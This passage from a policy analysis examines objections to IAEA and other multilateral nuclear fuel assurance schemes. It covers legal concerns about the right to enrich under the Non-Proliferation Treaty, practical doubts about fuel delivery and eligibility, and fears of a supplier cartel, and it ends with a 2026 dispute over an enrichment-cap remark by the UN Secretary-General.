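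A fuel assurance could also weaken the right to enrich by supporting the argument that national enrichment plants have become unnecessary, which was the sponsors' purpose. On the day the Board approved the IAEA's bank, Sam Nunn of the Nuclear Threat Initiative said in a statement quoted by Horner that the bank gave countries "an alternative to that choice", meaning the choice to enrich. Once a fuel guarantee exists, any government that builds a plant has to explain why it turned the guarantee down, and others may take a poor answer as a sign of military intent.

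A fuel guarantee addresses only one of the four motives Yudin lists for a national fuel cycle, which is security of supply. The others are commercial sales, prestige, and the wish for a "virtual" weapon capability, meaning the means to build a bomb quickly without having built one. The guarantee is also small. A country planning ten reactors could hardly treat a bank holding a single reactor load as a substitute for its own enrichment plant. The ordinary fuel market did more than any bank to make national enrichment look unnecessary.

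A government could answer the economic argument against enriching its own uranium by pointing out that suppliers might cut it off for political reasons. A working fuel bank weakens that answer, especially for states that justify enrichment by security of supply alone.

A third route is through export rules. Yudin suggested that the Nuclear Suppliers Group could agree to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology only to multilateral plants. This would need the consent of the Group's 46 members at the time, whereas a new universal agreement would need the consent of the 189 parties to the treaty and the four states then outside it. Every state would keep its right to develop enrichment by itself, but a state unable to do so would have nowhere to buy the technology. States that already had the technology would lose little. Yudin expected many non-nuclear-weapon states to regard such a rule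 as a violation of Article IV, and he doubted that the Group could reach a consensus on it.

In June 2011 the Group tightened its rules. It set conditions for buyers of these technologies, including membership of the treaty and full safeguards, but did not confine sales to multilateral plants. Its members had been arguing about such limits since Bush's speech of 2004, so the fuel banks are very unlikely to have caused the change. A supplier accused of ignoring the "fullest possible exchange" could still defend a refusal by replying that the customer had assured access to fuel. Developing countries were unlikely to accept that reply. At the 2010 Review Conference the non-aligned parties had demanded the "unimpeded and non-discriminatory transfer" of peaceful nuclear technology, which a promise of fuel does not provide.

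### A norm that begins as an option

The objectors had most reason to fear the fourth route, in which states come to see multilateral supply first as available, then as normal and finally as required. ElBaradei's three-stage plan followed roughly that order, starting with a fuel guarantee.

ElBaradei's own expert group examined the legal side of the later stages in *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (IAEA, 2005). It found that a binding rule against national enrichment and reprocessing would change the scope of Article IV. According to Argentina's account of the finding, such a rule would be a "fundamental change to existing international law" and could take effect only as a universal principle covering all states and all facilities.

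That finding protected the objectors because it confirmed that existing law let them run national plants. It also meant that any new rule would have to cover plants in the United States, Russia and France, whose governments had shown no interest in converting them. The experts also recorded that many states thought the nuclear-weapon states had made too little progress on disarmament, and that this discouraged some from supporting new restrictions that would fall mainly on states without nuclear weapons.

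Argentina called a multilateral-only rule "clearly not practicable" and doubted that much could be learned about preventing proliferation from the existing multinational fuel companies. Most of their members belonged to the same political and economic organisation and shared a security policy, and some already had nuclear weapons. An arrangement that works among allies might not reassure rivals, who most need reassurance.

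However, international law can also change without express agreement. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), the parties' later practice can affect how a treaty should be read if it shows that they agree on its meaning. A practice can also become customary law if states follow it widely and do so because they believe the law requires it. In both cases, other states may treat a state's silence as consent.

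A government that wants to keep its options open therefore has good reason to object early and on the record, even to a scheme that places no burden on it. This helps explain the opposition to the fuel banks. That opposition also limited the legal danger, because while Brazil, Argentina, Egypt, South Africa and most of the developing world kept objecting, nobody could plausibly say that the parties had agreed to give up national enrichment. The political effect is harder to stop, since a reactor vendor or an ally can treat enrichment as disreputable even if it is legal.

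The 2010 Review Conference, which adopted 64 actions by consensus, gave the objectors more protection. In Action 58, the parties agreed to keep discussing multilateral approaches to the fuel cycle, including fuel assurances, under the IAEA or in regional forums, without affecting treaty rights or national fuel-cycle policies. The conference also confirmed that each country's "choices and decisions" on peaceful uses and its fuel-cycle policies should be respected.

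Supporters of the banks could cite Action 58 as proof that every party accepted the subject as legitimate. Its condition about rights mattered more to the objectors, because it is hard to argue that a norm against national enrichment is forming when every party has just agreed to protect national policies. The action committed the parties only to talk, with no deadline. At the same conference, the non-aligned parties declared that they saw no room for "reinterpretation or setting of conditions" on peaceful uses.

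Fuel schemes can also make the right to nuclear energy more useful. Pellaud, who chaired the expert group, recalled in *Which Way Forward For Multilateral Approaches?* (2005) that earlier multilateral proposals were meant both to discourage the spread of weapons and to "buttress the right of all States" to peaceful nuclear energy. A country with one reactor and no hope of building an enrichment plant gains something from a fuel guarantee. But Argentina and Brazil were concerned about the right to produce fuel, and a guarantee of someone else's fuel does nothing for that right.

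### The guarantee of December 2010

Before the vote on the IAEA's fuel bank, its supporters tried to settle the matter in writing. The plan of November 2010 stated that the rights of member states, including the right to establish or expand their own fuel production, "shall remain intact", and that the assurance schemes were not to compromise or diminish those rights in any way. It added that a state would not have to give up a national fuel cycle to receive fuel from the bank, and that receiving the fuel would not affect that fuel cycle. An American official told Horner that the document's tone resulted from the discussions with other governments.

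It was a strong text, and no Board member voted against the bank. Horner nevertheless found that, by numerous accounts, suspicion persisted. The early renunciation conditions were one reason. Yudin thought they had created a "false impression" that multilateral schemes necessarily divide states into those with the technology and those without. He argued that full multilateral control would also put existing plants under shared ownership, and so treat states more equally than now. But no supplier had offered that, and the objectors were judging the proposals actually made.

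The guarantee ruled out the explicit condition, at least for the IAEA's bank, but the Board could not bind the Nuclear Suppliers Group or stop a government from citing the bank as a reason why Iran or anyone else had no need to enrich. The sponsors also still hoped to change what other countries did. The American official told Horner that non-proliferation was the paramount aim for the United States, though other supporters saw the bank more as an insurance policy. Objectors could read, on the same day, a promise that the bank would have no effect on national fuel cycles and Nunn's statement that it would offer an alternative to them. The two are compatible, since persuading a state is different from compelling it, but many of the objectors disliked the persuasion too.

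At a seminar that Yudin describes, Leslie Gumbi, a South African ambassador, said that multilateral arrangements should not "even hint at the possibility" that states should forgo domestic fuel production. No legal text could have met that standard while the bank's main sponsors spoke openly of dissuading states from such production.

The Group of 77 was still asking for the same protection in March 2011, when the Board took up the British Nuclear Fuel Assurance. The G-77 (2011) called for a full discussion of how the proposal might affect the right of all states to national fuel capabilities, "including enrichment". It also wanted to discuss the eligibility criteria and the supplier's power to revoke a licence, and asked why the IAEA had to sign an agreement that was essentially between two states. Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, delivered the statement for the whole group, with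 the support of the Non-Aligned Movement. Iran had an obvious interest in the subject, but the group was repeating positions from 2009 and 2010.

One guarantee did not end the argument, partly because the G-77 wanted the whole membership to agree on a framework that would apply to every proposal. Instead, each scheme had its own text, so a guarantee in one did not carry over to the next, and objectors had to examine each from the beginning. The British agreement especially warranted scrutiny because it gave the supplier's government a continuing say over the fuel.

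### The quarrel over the word "sensitive"

The same suspicion led to a dispute over the word "sensitive", which supplier states and most Western specialists apply to enrichment and reprocessing. During the IAEA discussions before the 2010 vote, some members objected to any attempt to discourage a peaceful technology because of its "alleged 'sensitivity'". Argentina had made a similar point in 2005, arguing that no technology is intrinsically bad, though its use can be.

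The IAEA's staff replied, in a memo that Horner quotes, that the Board itself had already identified enrichment and reprocessing as "sensitive technological areas" in rules on the safeguards that apply when the Agency gives technical help. The objectors could therefore hardly claim that the bank's supporters had invented the term. But the Board had used it to decide when help should come with safeguards, which does not imply that a state should go without the technology.

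Corey Hinderstein of the Nuclear Threat Initiative thought the debate showed how arguments at the IAEA sometimes "separated themselves from reality". She told Horner that acquiring the technology did not prove bad intentions, but that a later government might misuse it. The more countries that have it, the greater the chance that legal or illegal exports will take it to a country that misuses it. A.Q. Khan's network is a good example of such illegal exports. Physics also supports her argument, because a plant that makes reactor fuel has already done most of the work of making weapons material, which is not true of a reactor or a hospital's radiation source.

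Some non-supplier states deny that national fuel cycles carry any proliferation risk. Yudin was right to reject that position, and Argentina did not hold it. Argentina said in its 2005 paper that the Agency should, where appropriate, help to limit "activities considered sensitive" in specific and justified cases when international security was affected. It objected to general restrictions on states that had complied with every rule. It preferred to enforce the existing rules through inspection, wider use of the Additional Protocol and, for serious violations, action by the Security Council.

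As Argentina acknowledged, enforcement works only if governments agree to act, and by the time they do, the plant may already have been running for years. A general restriction avoids that delay but burdens many states that would never have cheated. The dispute over the word "sensitive" became a proxy for this choice. A rule for everyone looks reasonable if enrichment is dangerous in itself, but it looks like an insult to most states if the danger lies only in certain governments.

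### The dispute of December 2026 over an enrichment cap

Governments are still arguing over what the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows. On 5 December 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a settlement at the Doha Forum, a diplomatic conference. Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz, and the United States would accept Iran's right to enrich uranium for civilian use. Guterres said the treaty gives countries the right to enrich "up to 3.75%". The Jerusalem Post's *Guterres says Iran-US war can end if Hormuz reopens* added that the treaty sets no such limit. Other reports quoted him as saying "three point something percent".

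The proposal favoured Iran, since the United States wanted it to stop enriching altogether, but Iran still rejected the legal claim. Its mission in Vienna replied the next day that the treaty sets no limits on enrichment for peaceful purposes, such as 20% uranium for medical isotopes and higher levels for naval propulsion. The Dominican Republic Post's *Iran refutes UN chief’s claim that NPT caps enrichment* (2026), an article republished from Al Jazeera, quoted the reply and agreed that the treaty contains no number. According to Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026), a report from Iran's state broadcaster, the mission added that no other binding international instrument sets a 3% ceiling.

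Iran was right about the number. A ceiling of 3.75% would not make sense as a general rule, because many ordinary power reactors use fuel enriched to 4 or 5%. Iran's wider position is less secure. An Iranian diplomat, Kazem Gharibabadi, told reporters in a statement carried by Dawn that the legal criterion is whether a state has diverted nuclear material to military purposes. Under the conditional reading, a state's purpose matters before any diversion occurs, and a high level of enrichment with little civilian use is relevant evidence. The naval example is also awkward, because although the treaty bans nuclear explosives and not submarine reactors, it is odd to call a submarine reactor a peaceful use.

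The Security Council is another possible source of limits, which the mission's remark about a 3% ceiling did not address. In 2025 Britain, France and Germany used a clause of the 2015 nuclear deal to restore Council resolutions ordering Iran to suspend all enrichment, though Iran denies they are in force. Argentina's rule that only express agreement can limit the right therefore needs a qualification, because UN members agreed in advance, through the Charter, to carry out the Council's decisions. The Council can restrict one state without the consent of the others or any change to the treaty.

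Guterres did not explain where he had found his figure. Analysts cited in the Al Jazeera article suspected the 2015 deal, in which Iran accepted a cap of 3.67%. If they were right, Guterres took a limit that one country had accepted in a negotiated deal and, in a speech eleven years later, presented it as a rule for every party to the treaty. This is close to what the objectors to fuel assurances had feared, even though he was trying to help Iran. His statement met immediate resistance, as the law would lead one to expect while a state is willing to object. Iran corrected the number and, according to ABC Color's *Irán responde a Guterres que no le corresponde reconocer su derecho* (2026), also said that it was not for the Secretary-General to recognise its right to enrich or to say at what level.

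## Doubts that the schemes would deliver fuel when needed

The objectors had practical doubts as well as legal ones. In June 2009 the IAEA's Board discussed concrete proposals for the first time. The three proposals were the Agency's own fuel bank, Russia's reserve at Angarsk, and a German plan for a new enrichment plant on land that a host country would place under the Agency's control. María de los Milagros Donna Raballo, Argentina's chargé d'affaires in Vienna, said for the G-77 that none provided "a proper assurance of supply of nuclear fuel", and listed the reasons. The IAEA's secretariat answered members' questions in a note of 28 January 2010, which Lewis published in *More IAEA Fuel Bank Docs* (2011). The sponsors changed their schemes to address other points.

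After India's nuclear test in 1974, the United States temporarily held back nuclear material from all its customers, including countries that had no part in India's programme. Iran bought a 10% share in the enrichment company Eurodif in the 1970s but has never obtained enriched uranium from the company's plant in France.

Neither case is a clear example of a political cut-off. American deliveries soon resumed, and Iran itself withdrew from the Eurodif arrangement after its 1979 revolution, though it later demanded its share of the uranium. Yudin, who describes both cases, judged that political cut-offs had been quite rare. In *Multilateral Nuclear Fuel Supply Guarantees and Spent Fuel Management*, Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, found no example of a state with comprehensive safeguards that had to shut down a power reactor because someone denied it fuel.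 The risk was therefore small, but a government about to spend billions on a reactor that will run for decades might still want to insure against it.

### Fuel assemblies

The fuel banks stock uranium hexafluoride, which a reactor cannot burn. A power plant needs fuel assemblies, which are bundles of sealed metal tubes filled with uranium oxide pellets. Donna Raballo said it would be impossible to supply such fuel at short notice, especially to a country with no fabrication plant of its own. The reactor's manufacturer also usually owns the assemblies' design and production method, so another company may have no right to copy them.

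Supporters of the banks replied that fabrication is much less concentrated than enrichment. Yudin counted 34 fabrication plants in 18 countries, compared with 13 large enrichment plants in nine. Making ordinary reactor fuel from LEU also poses little proliferation risk, so a worried country could build its own fabrication plant without alarming its neighbours. A report to the Board in June 2007 suggested cheaper precautions, such as contracts with several fabricators or a stock of spare assemblies at the reactor. A later IAEA presentation also suggested fuel contract clauses that would widen the choice of fabricators in an emergency.

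These replies help a large customer more than a small one. Not all of the 34 plants make fuel for every reactor, and only two or three companies may make it for a given design. Goldschmidt thought it virtually impossible for the owner of a first reactor to spread its purchases among suppliers. He also pointed out that the fuel needs export licences from both the country that enriched the uranium and the country where the fabricator works. A government that has quarrelled with one supplier state may need a licence from one of that state's allies.

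Goldschmidt did see one strong sign that governments treat finished fuel leniently. In December 2006 the Security Council barred states from helping Iran's enrichment programme, but it exempted LEU already built into assemblies for light-water reactors, the most common type. The exemption did not cover loose LEU, the form the banks offer. An enrichment plant can take in hexafluoride directly and enrich it further, so suppliers have more reason to worry about shipping it than finished assemblies.

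The G-77 was right that a store of LEU does not assure a supply of fuel. Whether the banks are still useful depends on how long fabrication takes and how much fuel the reactor's owner keeps in reserve.

### A single reactor that loses its supplier

Suppose a country has one 1,000-megawatt reactor and buys complete fuel from the company that built it. The reactor uses about 20 tonnes of LEU a year, so the 60 to 80 tonnes planned for the IAEA's bank would keep it running for three or four years. That is enough for three or four yearly refuellings, or for two if the operator refuels every 18 months, as many do, and needs about 30 tonnes each time. A new reactor waiting for its first full core would need the whole stock.

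The bank would therefore hold enough uranium for this country, but Yudin says that fabricating the fuel and delivering it to the reactor typically takes 12 to 18 months. The timetable below assumes yearly refuelling and a supplier that stops deliveries one month after a refuelling. It also assumes, optimistically, that the country needs only three months to try other sellers, apply to the IAEA, sign an agreement, pay, and get the uranium to a fabricator.

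| Months since the last refuelling | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | The supplier stops deliveries |
| 4 | LEU from the bank reaches a fabricator |
| 12 | The reactor runs out of fuel |
| 16 to 22 | New assemblies arrive |
| 24 | The reactor would run out if its owner had kept one spare refuelling on site |

Without spare fuel, the reactor would stand idle for four to ten months. At $50 per megawatt-hour, a reactor of this size earns about $1.2 million a day, so the owner would lose roughly $145 million to $365 million in sales before the reactor could use the bank's uranium.

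One spare refuelling on site would close the gap. In 2010 the LEU would have cost about $40 million and fabrication perhaps $6 million. At 7% interest, holding this stock would cost a little over $3 million a year, which is less than three days of lost sales. The owner can do this without the IAEA's help. Goldschmidt recommended that owners of a first reactor keep a proportionally larger stock of assemblies than bigger utilities do. He also suggested that neighbouring newcomers, such as the Gulf states, set up a joint company to buy their fuel, since a larger customer could deal with several suppliers.

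The timetable depends on finding a fabricator that already makes fuel for the reactor's design, usually the company that built the reactor or an established competitor. In 2009 the Russian company TVEL made nearly all the fuel for Russian-designed reactors, and Westinghouse was its only serious rival. A fabricator new to a design has to test its assemblies and satisfy the national regulator, which can take years. If the company that cut off the country was also its only qualified fabricator, the bank would be of little help, even if the country kept a spare reload of fuel on site.

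The banks work best when only the enrichment contract fails, because the fabricator still has the order in its schedule and can use the bank's uranium in place of the missing delivery. The delay could then be much shorter. Many large utilities would be in this position because they buy each stage of their fuel separately. A newcomer that buys everything from one vendor would not be, yet an American official told Horner that the bank was meant for countries whose programmes were "just starting out".

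### Natural uranium

About a tenth of the world's power reactors use heavy water, which lets them run on natural uranium. In a statement delivered by an Argentine diplomat, the G-77 complained that the schemes offered these reactors nothing. Argentina had reason to raise the point because both of its working power reactors were of this type.

No sponsor offered a stock of natural uranium. Japan came closest, since it wanted the IAEA's proposed database to list members' capacity to supply uranium as well as enrichment. Natural uranium is plentiful, and the IAEA estimated in 2007 that known resources would last at least a hundred years at the current rate of use, but suppliers can still refuse to sell it. Goldschmidt noted that many utilities still remembered the cartel of uranium suppliers in the mid-1970s. India would not have qualified for the banks, but its experience shows that export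 restrictions can leave heavy-water reactors short of fuel. In 2007 and 2008 its heavy-water reactors ran far below capacity for lack of uranium, partly because export rules prevented most foreign companies from selling uranium to India.

The sponsors could have added a year's supply of natural uranium for several heavy-water reactors at a modest cost. A 700-megawatt reactor of this type uses about 90 tonnes a year, which was worth around $10 million at 2009 prices. But these reactors do not need enriched uranium, so a stock of natural uranium would not have persuaded anyone to give up enrichment, and the sponsors had little reason to provide one. The G-77 argued that the sponsors should deal with natural uranium to dispel the perception that they wanted to discourage enrichment. The omission shows the group was right that preventing interruptions in general was not the sponsors' main purpose.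 It does not prove bad faith, since the sponsors had said openly that they hoped to make enrichment less attractive.

### Deciding whether a cut-off is political

Under the 2009 proposals, the IAEA would release fuel only if a supply had stopped for reasons that were neither technical nor commercial. The G-77 pointed out that a government that halted a delivery could "easily claim" a technical or commercial reason to block the mechanism. It might also use its influence inside the IAEA to keep the Agency from stepping in.

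The nuclear industry wanted back-up fuel supplies used only for political disruptions unrelated to proliferation. According to the World Nuclear Association, experience had shown that the market could handle technical and economic disruptions. This limit keeps a public stockpile from competing with commercial sellers, but it also requires someone to establish why a delivery stopped.

Goldschmidt supported the banks, but he thought this would be one of their most difficult problems. The IAEA does not know the commercial terms of fuel contracts and is not competent to rule on whether either side broke them. He expected the question would have to go to a panel of three arbitrators, which could take months or even years. In the example above, a year of arbitration would delay the new assemblies until 28 to 34 months after the last refuelling. The reactor would stand idle for at least four months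 even if its owner had kept a spare refuelling.

The sponsors dealt better with the worry about obstruction inside the IAEA. Under the plan Russia circulated in February 2009, the Board would have had to approve each supply agreement separately, so a supplier state with a seat could have lobbied against a customer it had cut off. The version the Board approved that November left the decision to the Director General. Arms Control Today reported that the secretariat also thought uranium bought for the IAEA's bank should not require the consent of the state that supplied it. Otherwise that state could have vetoed a release.

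Under the British assurance, by contrast, the supplier's government promises in advance to grant the export licence once the IAEA's Director General has certified that the customer qualifies. Harvey, in *From Theory to Reality*, a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, acknowledged that the government could still break its promise and that no court would punish it. But a refusal would look purely political, because the IAEA would already have certified the customer. That might embarrass the government, but the customer would still not have its fuel.

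The IAEA's present rules for its own bank no longer require a supply disruption to be politically motivated. They refer only to a disruption "due to exceptional circumstances" (Dalton 2019), so an applicant does not have to prove why its supplier stopped deliveries. Yudin had suggested a similar bank that would respond to any disruption unrelated to non-proliferation, perhaps even a commercial one.

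The G-77 was right about the trigger in the proposals it had in front of it. The wider wording meets most of the objection for the IAEA's bank, but not for Angarsk, where the cause of the disruption still matters.

### Safeguards reports and eligibility

The proposals excluded any state about which the Board was considering a specific report on safeguards. The G-77 called this test unacceptable, saying that some reports had merely responded to allegations and that others had asked states to do more than the law required. The group named no countries, but the second complaint fits Iran, which the Board had repeatedly asked to suspend enrichment.

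The test could affect less controversial countries, such as Egypt. In February 2005 the Director General reported to the Board that Egypt had failed to declare some past nuclear experiments. The Board never found Egypt in breach of its obligations, but under the rules proposed in 2009, Egypt would still have been shut out while the Board considered the report.

Harvey thought the criteria fairly objective, because a majority of the Board's 35 members could reject a spurious accusation. But the rule excludes a state while its case is open, and the Board can take years to close one. A country that has fallen out with powerful governments is more likely than others both to lose its supplier and to face accusations from those governments. The assurance might therefore lapse when the country most needed it.

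The sponsors needed some eligibility test, since nobody wanted the IAEA to send uranium to a state that was cheating. Goldschmidt found the open-issue rule "perfectly relevant" and proposed much stricter conditions. Recipients would need an Additional Protocol, and the IAEA could have no questions about their programmes left unresolved for more than a year. Like the six-country concept, these conditions would have excluded Argentina, Brazil and Egypt.

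Developing countries did not all want weaker conditions. Leslie Gumbi, the South African ambassador, told the seminar in March 2009 that some states were concerned that the proposals generally did not mention membership in the Non-Proliferation Treaty or comprehensive safeguards. Without those conditions, states outside the treaty might have received the same benefits as states that had accepted its limits. In a Carnegie Endowment commentary published before the June meeting, Goldschmidt asked why the criteria included nothing on nuclear safety or security.

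The final rules addressed several of these complaints. Recipients must have comprehensive safeguards and follow the IAEA's safety and security guidelines. The British government originally required an Additional Protocol for its scheme but dropped this condition before the Board voted. Harvey thought it probably did so because the protocol is optional, states such as Egypt would not accept pressure to join it, and neither fuel bank required it. All three schemes kept the open-issue rule.

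The sponsors were right to insist on a safeguards test, but the critics were right that the one they chose was flawed. A better rule would have excluded a state only after the Board had found it in breach, or had at least voted that a concern was serious. The banks were stricter than the Security Council in one respect. Iran could not have drawn on either of them, yet Russia lawfully delivered the first fuel for Iran's Bushehr reactor in December 2007, a year after the Council imposed sanctions.

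### Cost and benefit

The G-77 expected the IAEA's bank to be expensive to set up and run. The group said that even if donors paid for everything, the project would take up senior officials' attention and bring members "very little added value". It conceded that the Russian reserve might cost the Agency less.

The complaint about money turned out to be the weakest. Russia paid for its own reserve, and the IAEA said that proceeds from any sale would go towards refilling it. Donors gave $150 million for the IAEA's own bank, and the Agency expected this to cover 20 years of operation, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA fuel bank receives first delivery of uranium*. Members did not have to pay through the regular budget.

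The group had better reasons to worry about the Agency's priorities. The IAEA's regular budget was then about €300 million a year, and donors were offering more than a third of that for a stock that the secretariat described as "designed to be used rarely". At the same Board meeting, the G-77 complained that the Agency's technical cooperation programme, which helps developing countries with medicine, farming and water as well as power, still lacked sufficient and predictable funds. The group also argued that the availability of money did not justify rushing ahead, relying on IAEA rules that let the Agency accept a gift tied to a particular purpose only if its governing bodies have already authorised the project.

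Some specialists in supplier states shared these doubts. PNNL, an American government laboratory, studied the roles that the proposals would give the IAEA and concluded that some would probably burden the Agency or cost more than the added assurance was worth. For example, the Agency might lack the skills to manage a nuclear facility. PNNL also questioned whether the IAEA should own nuclear material at all, since it would then have to inspect itself. These concerns give some support to the G-77's objection to the German plan, that an intergovernmental body should not administer a commercial enrichment company, though the German government wanted a separate company to run the plant, with the IAEA as regulator. Goldschmidt doubted that an owner of enrichment technology such as Urenco, the British, Dutch and German company, would see much profit in the plan.

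John Ritch, the head of the World Nuclear Association, argued that states that kept the rules could already buy fuel, and that governments that wanted weapons would dismiss any assurance as unreliable. "Whose behaviour then will the fuel bank change?" he asked in March 2009, in remarks that Yudin quotes. In the text of the British scheme, which the IAEA published, even the sponsors acknowledged that the market worked, and they gave confidence in future supply as their reason for offering further assurance.

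Yudin replied that people who see no need for a bank underestimate the value of precautions, and that a long journey has to start with a single step. The first point is reasonable, because a back-up that nobody uses can still reassure people, as fire insurance does, and this one cost members little. The second point would have worried the objectors more than it reassured them, because they already suspected that the bank was a first step towards limits on national enrichment.

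### Whether a better scheme would have satisfied the critics

Some evidence suggests that the practical objections were sincere. Taous Feroukhi, the Algerian diplomat who chaired the Board in June 2009, recorded members' questions about the trigger, the eligibility criteria, natural uranium and cost. An American official told Horner and Meier that the discussion had moved from "general rhetorical comments" to questions about how the schemes would work in practice. Several of the questions led to better rules, and Charles Curtis, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, accepted that some were legitimate.

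At the same meeting, members also questioned whether a national enrichment capability was a proliferation risk at all, an objection that no change to the trigger could have answered. A person familiar with the talks told Horner and Meier that the scepticism reflected "larger trust and credibility issues". In September Antonio Guerreiro, Brazil's ambassador to the IAEA, said that nobody should view the exercise of an inalienable right with suspicion.

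The sponsors had given the critics reason for distrust. According to the NTI, Russia promised that its reserve would carry no requirement to give up any rights, "explicit or implicit". Two years earlier, however, Ruchkin (2007) had told an industry meeting, in *International Uranium Enrichment Centre in Angarsk and International Assurances of Supply*, that one of the three main aims of Russia's enrichment centre on the same site was to discourage its foreign members from developing enrichment. Sam Nunn's remarks on the day the Board approved the IAEA's bank later gave a similar impression.

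Improving the schemes would also have created a difficulty for the critics. The G-77 wanted a proper assurance of fuel, but it also opposed any proposal designed to discourage states from developing their own fuel cycle. A bank that could send finished assemblies to any reactor within weeks would have greatly helped a country with one reactor and no plans to enrich. Harvey suggested that adding fabrication to the assurances might ease the concern about rights by showing that the sponsors cared about more than enrichment. It might have done so for countries that only wanted fuel, but governments that wanted to enrich would have lost one of their best practical arguments, that they needed their own plants for energy security.

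The Board's vote to approve the IAEA's bank in December 2010 suggests that the leading critics cared more about rights than about reliable delivery. The bank still offered no finished fuel and nothing for heavy-water reactors, and its open-issue rule was still in place, yet no member voted against it. If those defects had been the main reason for the opposition, some members would probably have held out until the sponsors fixed them. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa abstained, but all three had an interest in enrichment that a better-designed bank would not have satisfied.

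## Objections to supplier control and to how decisions were made

Even a fuel bank that delivered finished fuel within weeks would have left enrichment under the control of the same few states. Many governments objected to that concentration and to how supplier states brought their proposals to the IAEA.

### The fear of a cartel

Four companies held about 97% of the international enrichment market in 2010, by Yudin's count. They were Tekhsnabexport of Russia, USEC of the United States, French-controlled Eurodif, and Urenco, run jointly by Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. Buyelwa Sonjica, South Africa's minister of minerals and energy, warned against "another kind of cartel" that would shut out even states that met all their safeguards obligations.

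The World Nuclear Association's original plan resembled a cartel, because suppliers would have divided up orders and made their customers promise not to compete with them. In most industries, such an arrangement would soon draw regulators' attention. The association later dropped the requirement to promise this, but the impression lasted. Rodrigo Moreira Penna, whom Yudin quotes, argued in 2010 that supporters of multilateral schemes wanted to legitimise a "nuclear cartel", with customers buying only from the existing suppliers.

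At a seminar in March 2009, the South African ambassador Leslie Gumbi quoted two Western writers, John Thomson and Geoffrey Forden, who had asked why only a few countries should sell nuclear services if the business is profitable, and why those countries are so keen to keep it if it is not. The question leaves out the suppliers' stated reason, which was to stop the means of making bomb material from spreading, and the advantage of established sellers. Yudin expected a newcomer's technology to be decades behind, and thought that existing and planned plants could meet demand for twenty years even if nuclear power grew quickly. Enrichment could therefore be profitable for Urenco but not for a country starting from nothing.

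A cartel might still have raised prices. At 2010 prices, a doubling would have cost the owner of a large reactor an extra $16 million a year, about what it earned from two weeks of electricity sales. That would not justify building an enrichment plant for one or two reactors. Dependence was the more serious worry. Even counting companies that might soon enter the market, Yudin found only eight suppliers in nine countries, most of them political allies.

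Some suppliers offered other states a share of the business, as Russia did at Angarsk and France did in Eurodif, where Belgium, Iran, Italy and Spain invested. In both cases the host state ran the plant and kept the technology to itself, which the industry calls a "black box" arrangement. According to Gumbi, non-supplier states saw this as a way to limit technology transfer, and it was unlikely to work for long because centrifuges were becoming cheaper and easier to obtain. Gumbi also conceded that most of these states would need a long time to master enrichment, which suggests that the limits still had some effect.

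### A second division between states

Of the six states that sold enrichment on the world market, four had nuclear weapons. The other two, Germany and the Netherlands, were NATO allies of three of those four. Reserving enrichment for the existing suppliers would therefore have given a second privilege to much the same group that already had nuclear weapons. Some non-nuclear states saw the supplier system as a distorted implementation of Article IV, according to *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2017), a text from the Indian anti-nuclear coalition CNDP.

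Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, put this objection most harshly in December 2010, saying that the Agency's fuel bank would lead to "nuclear apartheid". The phrase fits Bush's 2004 plan better than it fits the bank, which let its customers enrich uranium. Iran also had its own grievance, because the bank's rules excluded it.

The critics tied this complaint to disarmament. Abdelaziz (2009), in *Identical letters dated 11 September 2009 from the Permanent Representative of Egypt*, sent the Security Council the positions Non-Aligned Movement leaders had adopted that July. The leaders called nuclear disarmament their highest priority, complained of its slow pace, and said it should advance in parallel with efforts against proliferation. Gumbi had made the same link in March, saying that a state cannot proliferate what it does not have.

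In April 2010 the United States and Russia signed New START, a treaty reducing their long-range nuclear weapons. A month later, at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference, Egypt's foreign minister congratulated them but denied that such steps committed anyone else to new obligations (*Address by H.E. Ahmed Aboul-Gheit*, 2010). The Egyptian ambassador Maged Abdelaziz had also said that non-nuclear states would not take on more obligations each time disarmament progressed, as quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group.

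These positions left the suppliers little to bargain with. Non-nuclear states could refuse new limits whether disarmament stalled or advanced, because nuclear-weapon states were either breaking their promise or only doing what Article VI already required. This is a sound reading of the treaty, but it applies to new obligations, and none of the three schemes that the Board approved created one for a state that stayed out. Aboul-Gheit nevertheless listed the fuel bank among the "additional restrictions" he opposed, along with a demand that states accept the Additional Protocol as a condition of supply, which would have been a real burden on Egypt.

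Yudin argued that the link between enrichment and disarmament also works in the opposite direction, because nuclear-armed states may be less willing to disarm if dozens of others could build a bomb quickly. Governments that want disarmament therefore have a reason to want limits on enrichment, though not limits that apply only to them.

### Distrust of the Nuclear Suppliers Group

Aboul-Gheit also said that an international fuel bank would "codify the negative practices" of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The United States had proposed the group after India's 1974 test, partly to bring in exporters that had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members agree on their guidelines by consensus and apply them through their own export laws.

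The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines go further than Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they require buyers without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, not only the material involved in an export. They also cover goods with both nuclear and other uses, require physical protection, and say exporters should take particular care with enrichment and reprocessing plants. Buyers outside the group have no say in these rules and cannot easily buy elsewhere, since the group includes nearly all the major exporters.

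The non-aligned leaders wanted such controls to be settled through universal negotiations and any control arrangement to be open to all states. *Article IV and the nuclear fuel cycle* (Acheson 2008), written for a disarmament organisation, reports that Indonesia's delegate extended the complaint to the fuel schemes at a treaty meeting in May 2008. The delegate said that the suppliers' group already governed the market, and that "business interests of the industry" had too much influence on the new proposals as well.

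The group's treatment of India strengthened the critics' case. In September 2008, under pressure from the United States, France, Russia and Britain, the other members agreed to exempt India from the rule requiring safeguards on all its nuclear material. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had tested nuclear weapons. Aboul-Gheit complained that countries deemed responsible received every benefit, "even if they are outside the Treaty", while others might lose those benefits without any evidence against them. The fuel bank's final rules excluded India, which made it fairer than the suppliers' group on this point.

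Argentina, Brazil and South Africa were leading critics, but they were also members of the group, and each could block a decision. Argentina and Brazil later secured an exemption from one export rule. The complaint about exclusion therefore carried more weight from Egypt, Indonesia and Malaysia, which were not members.

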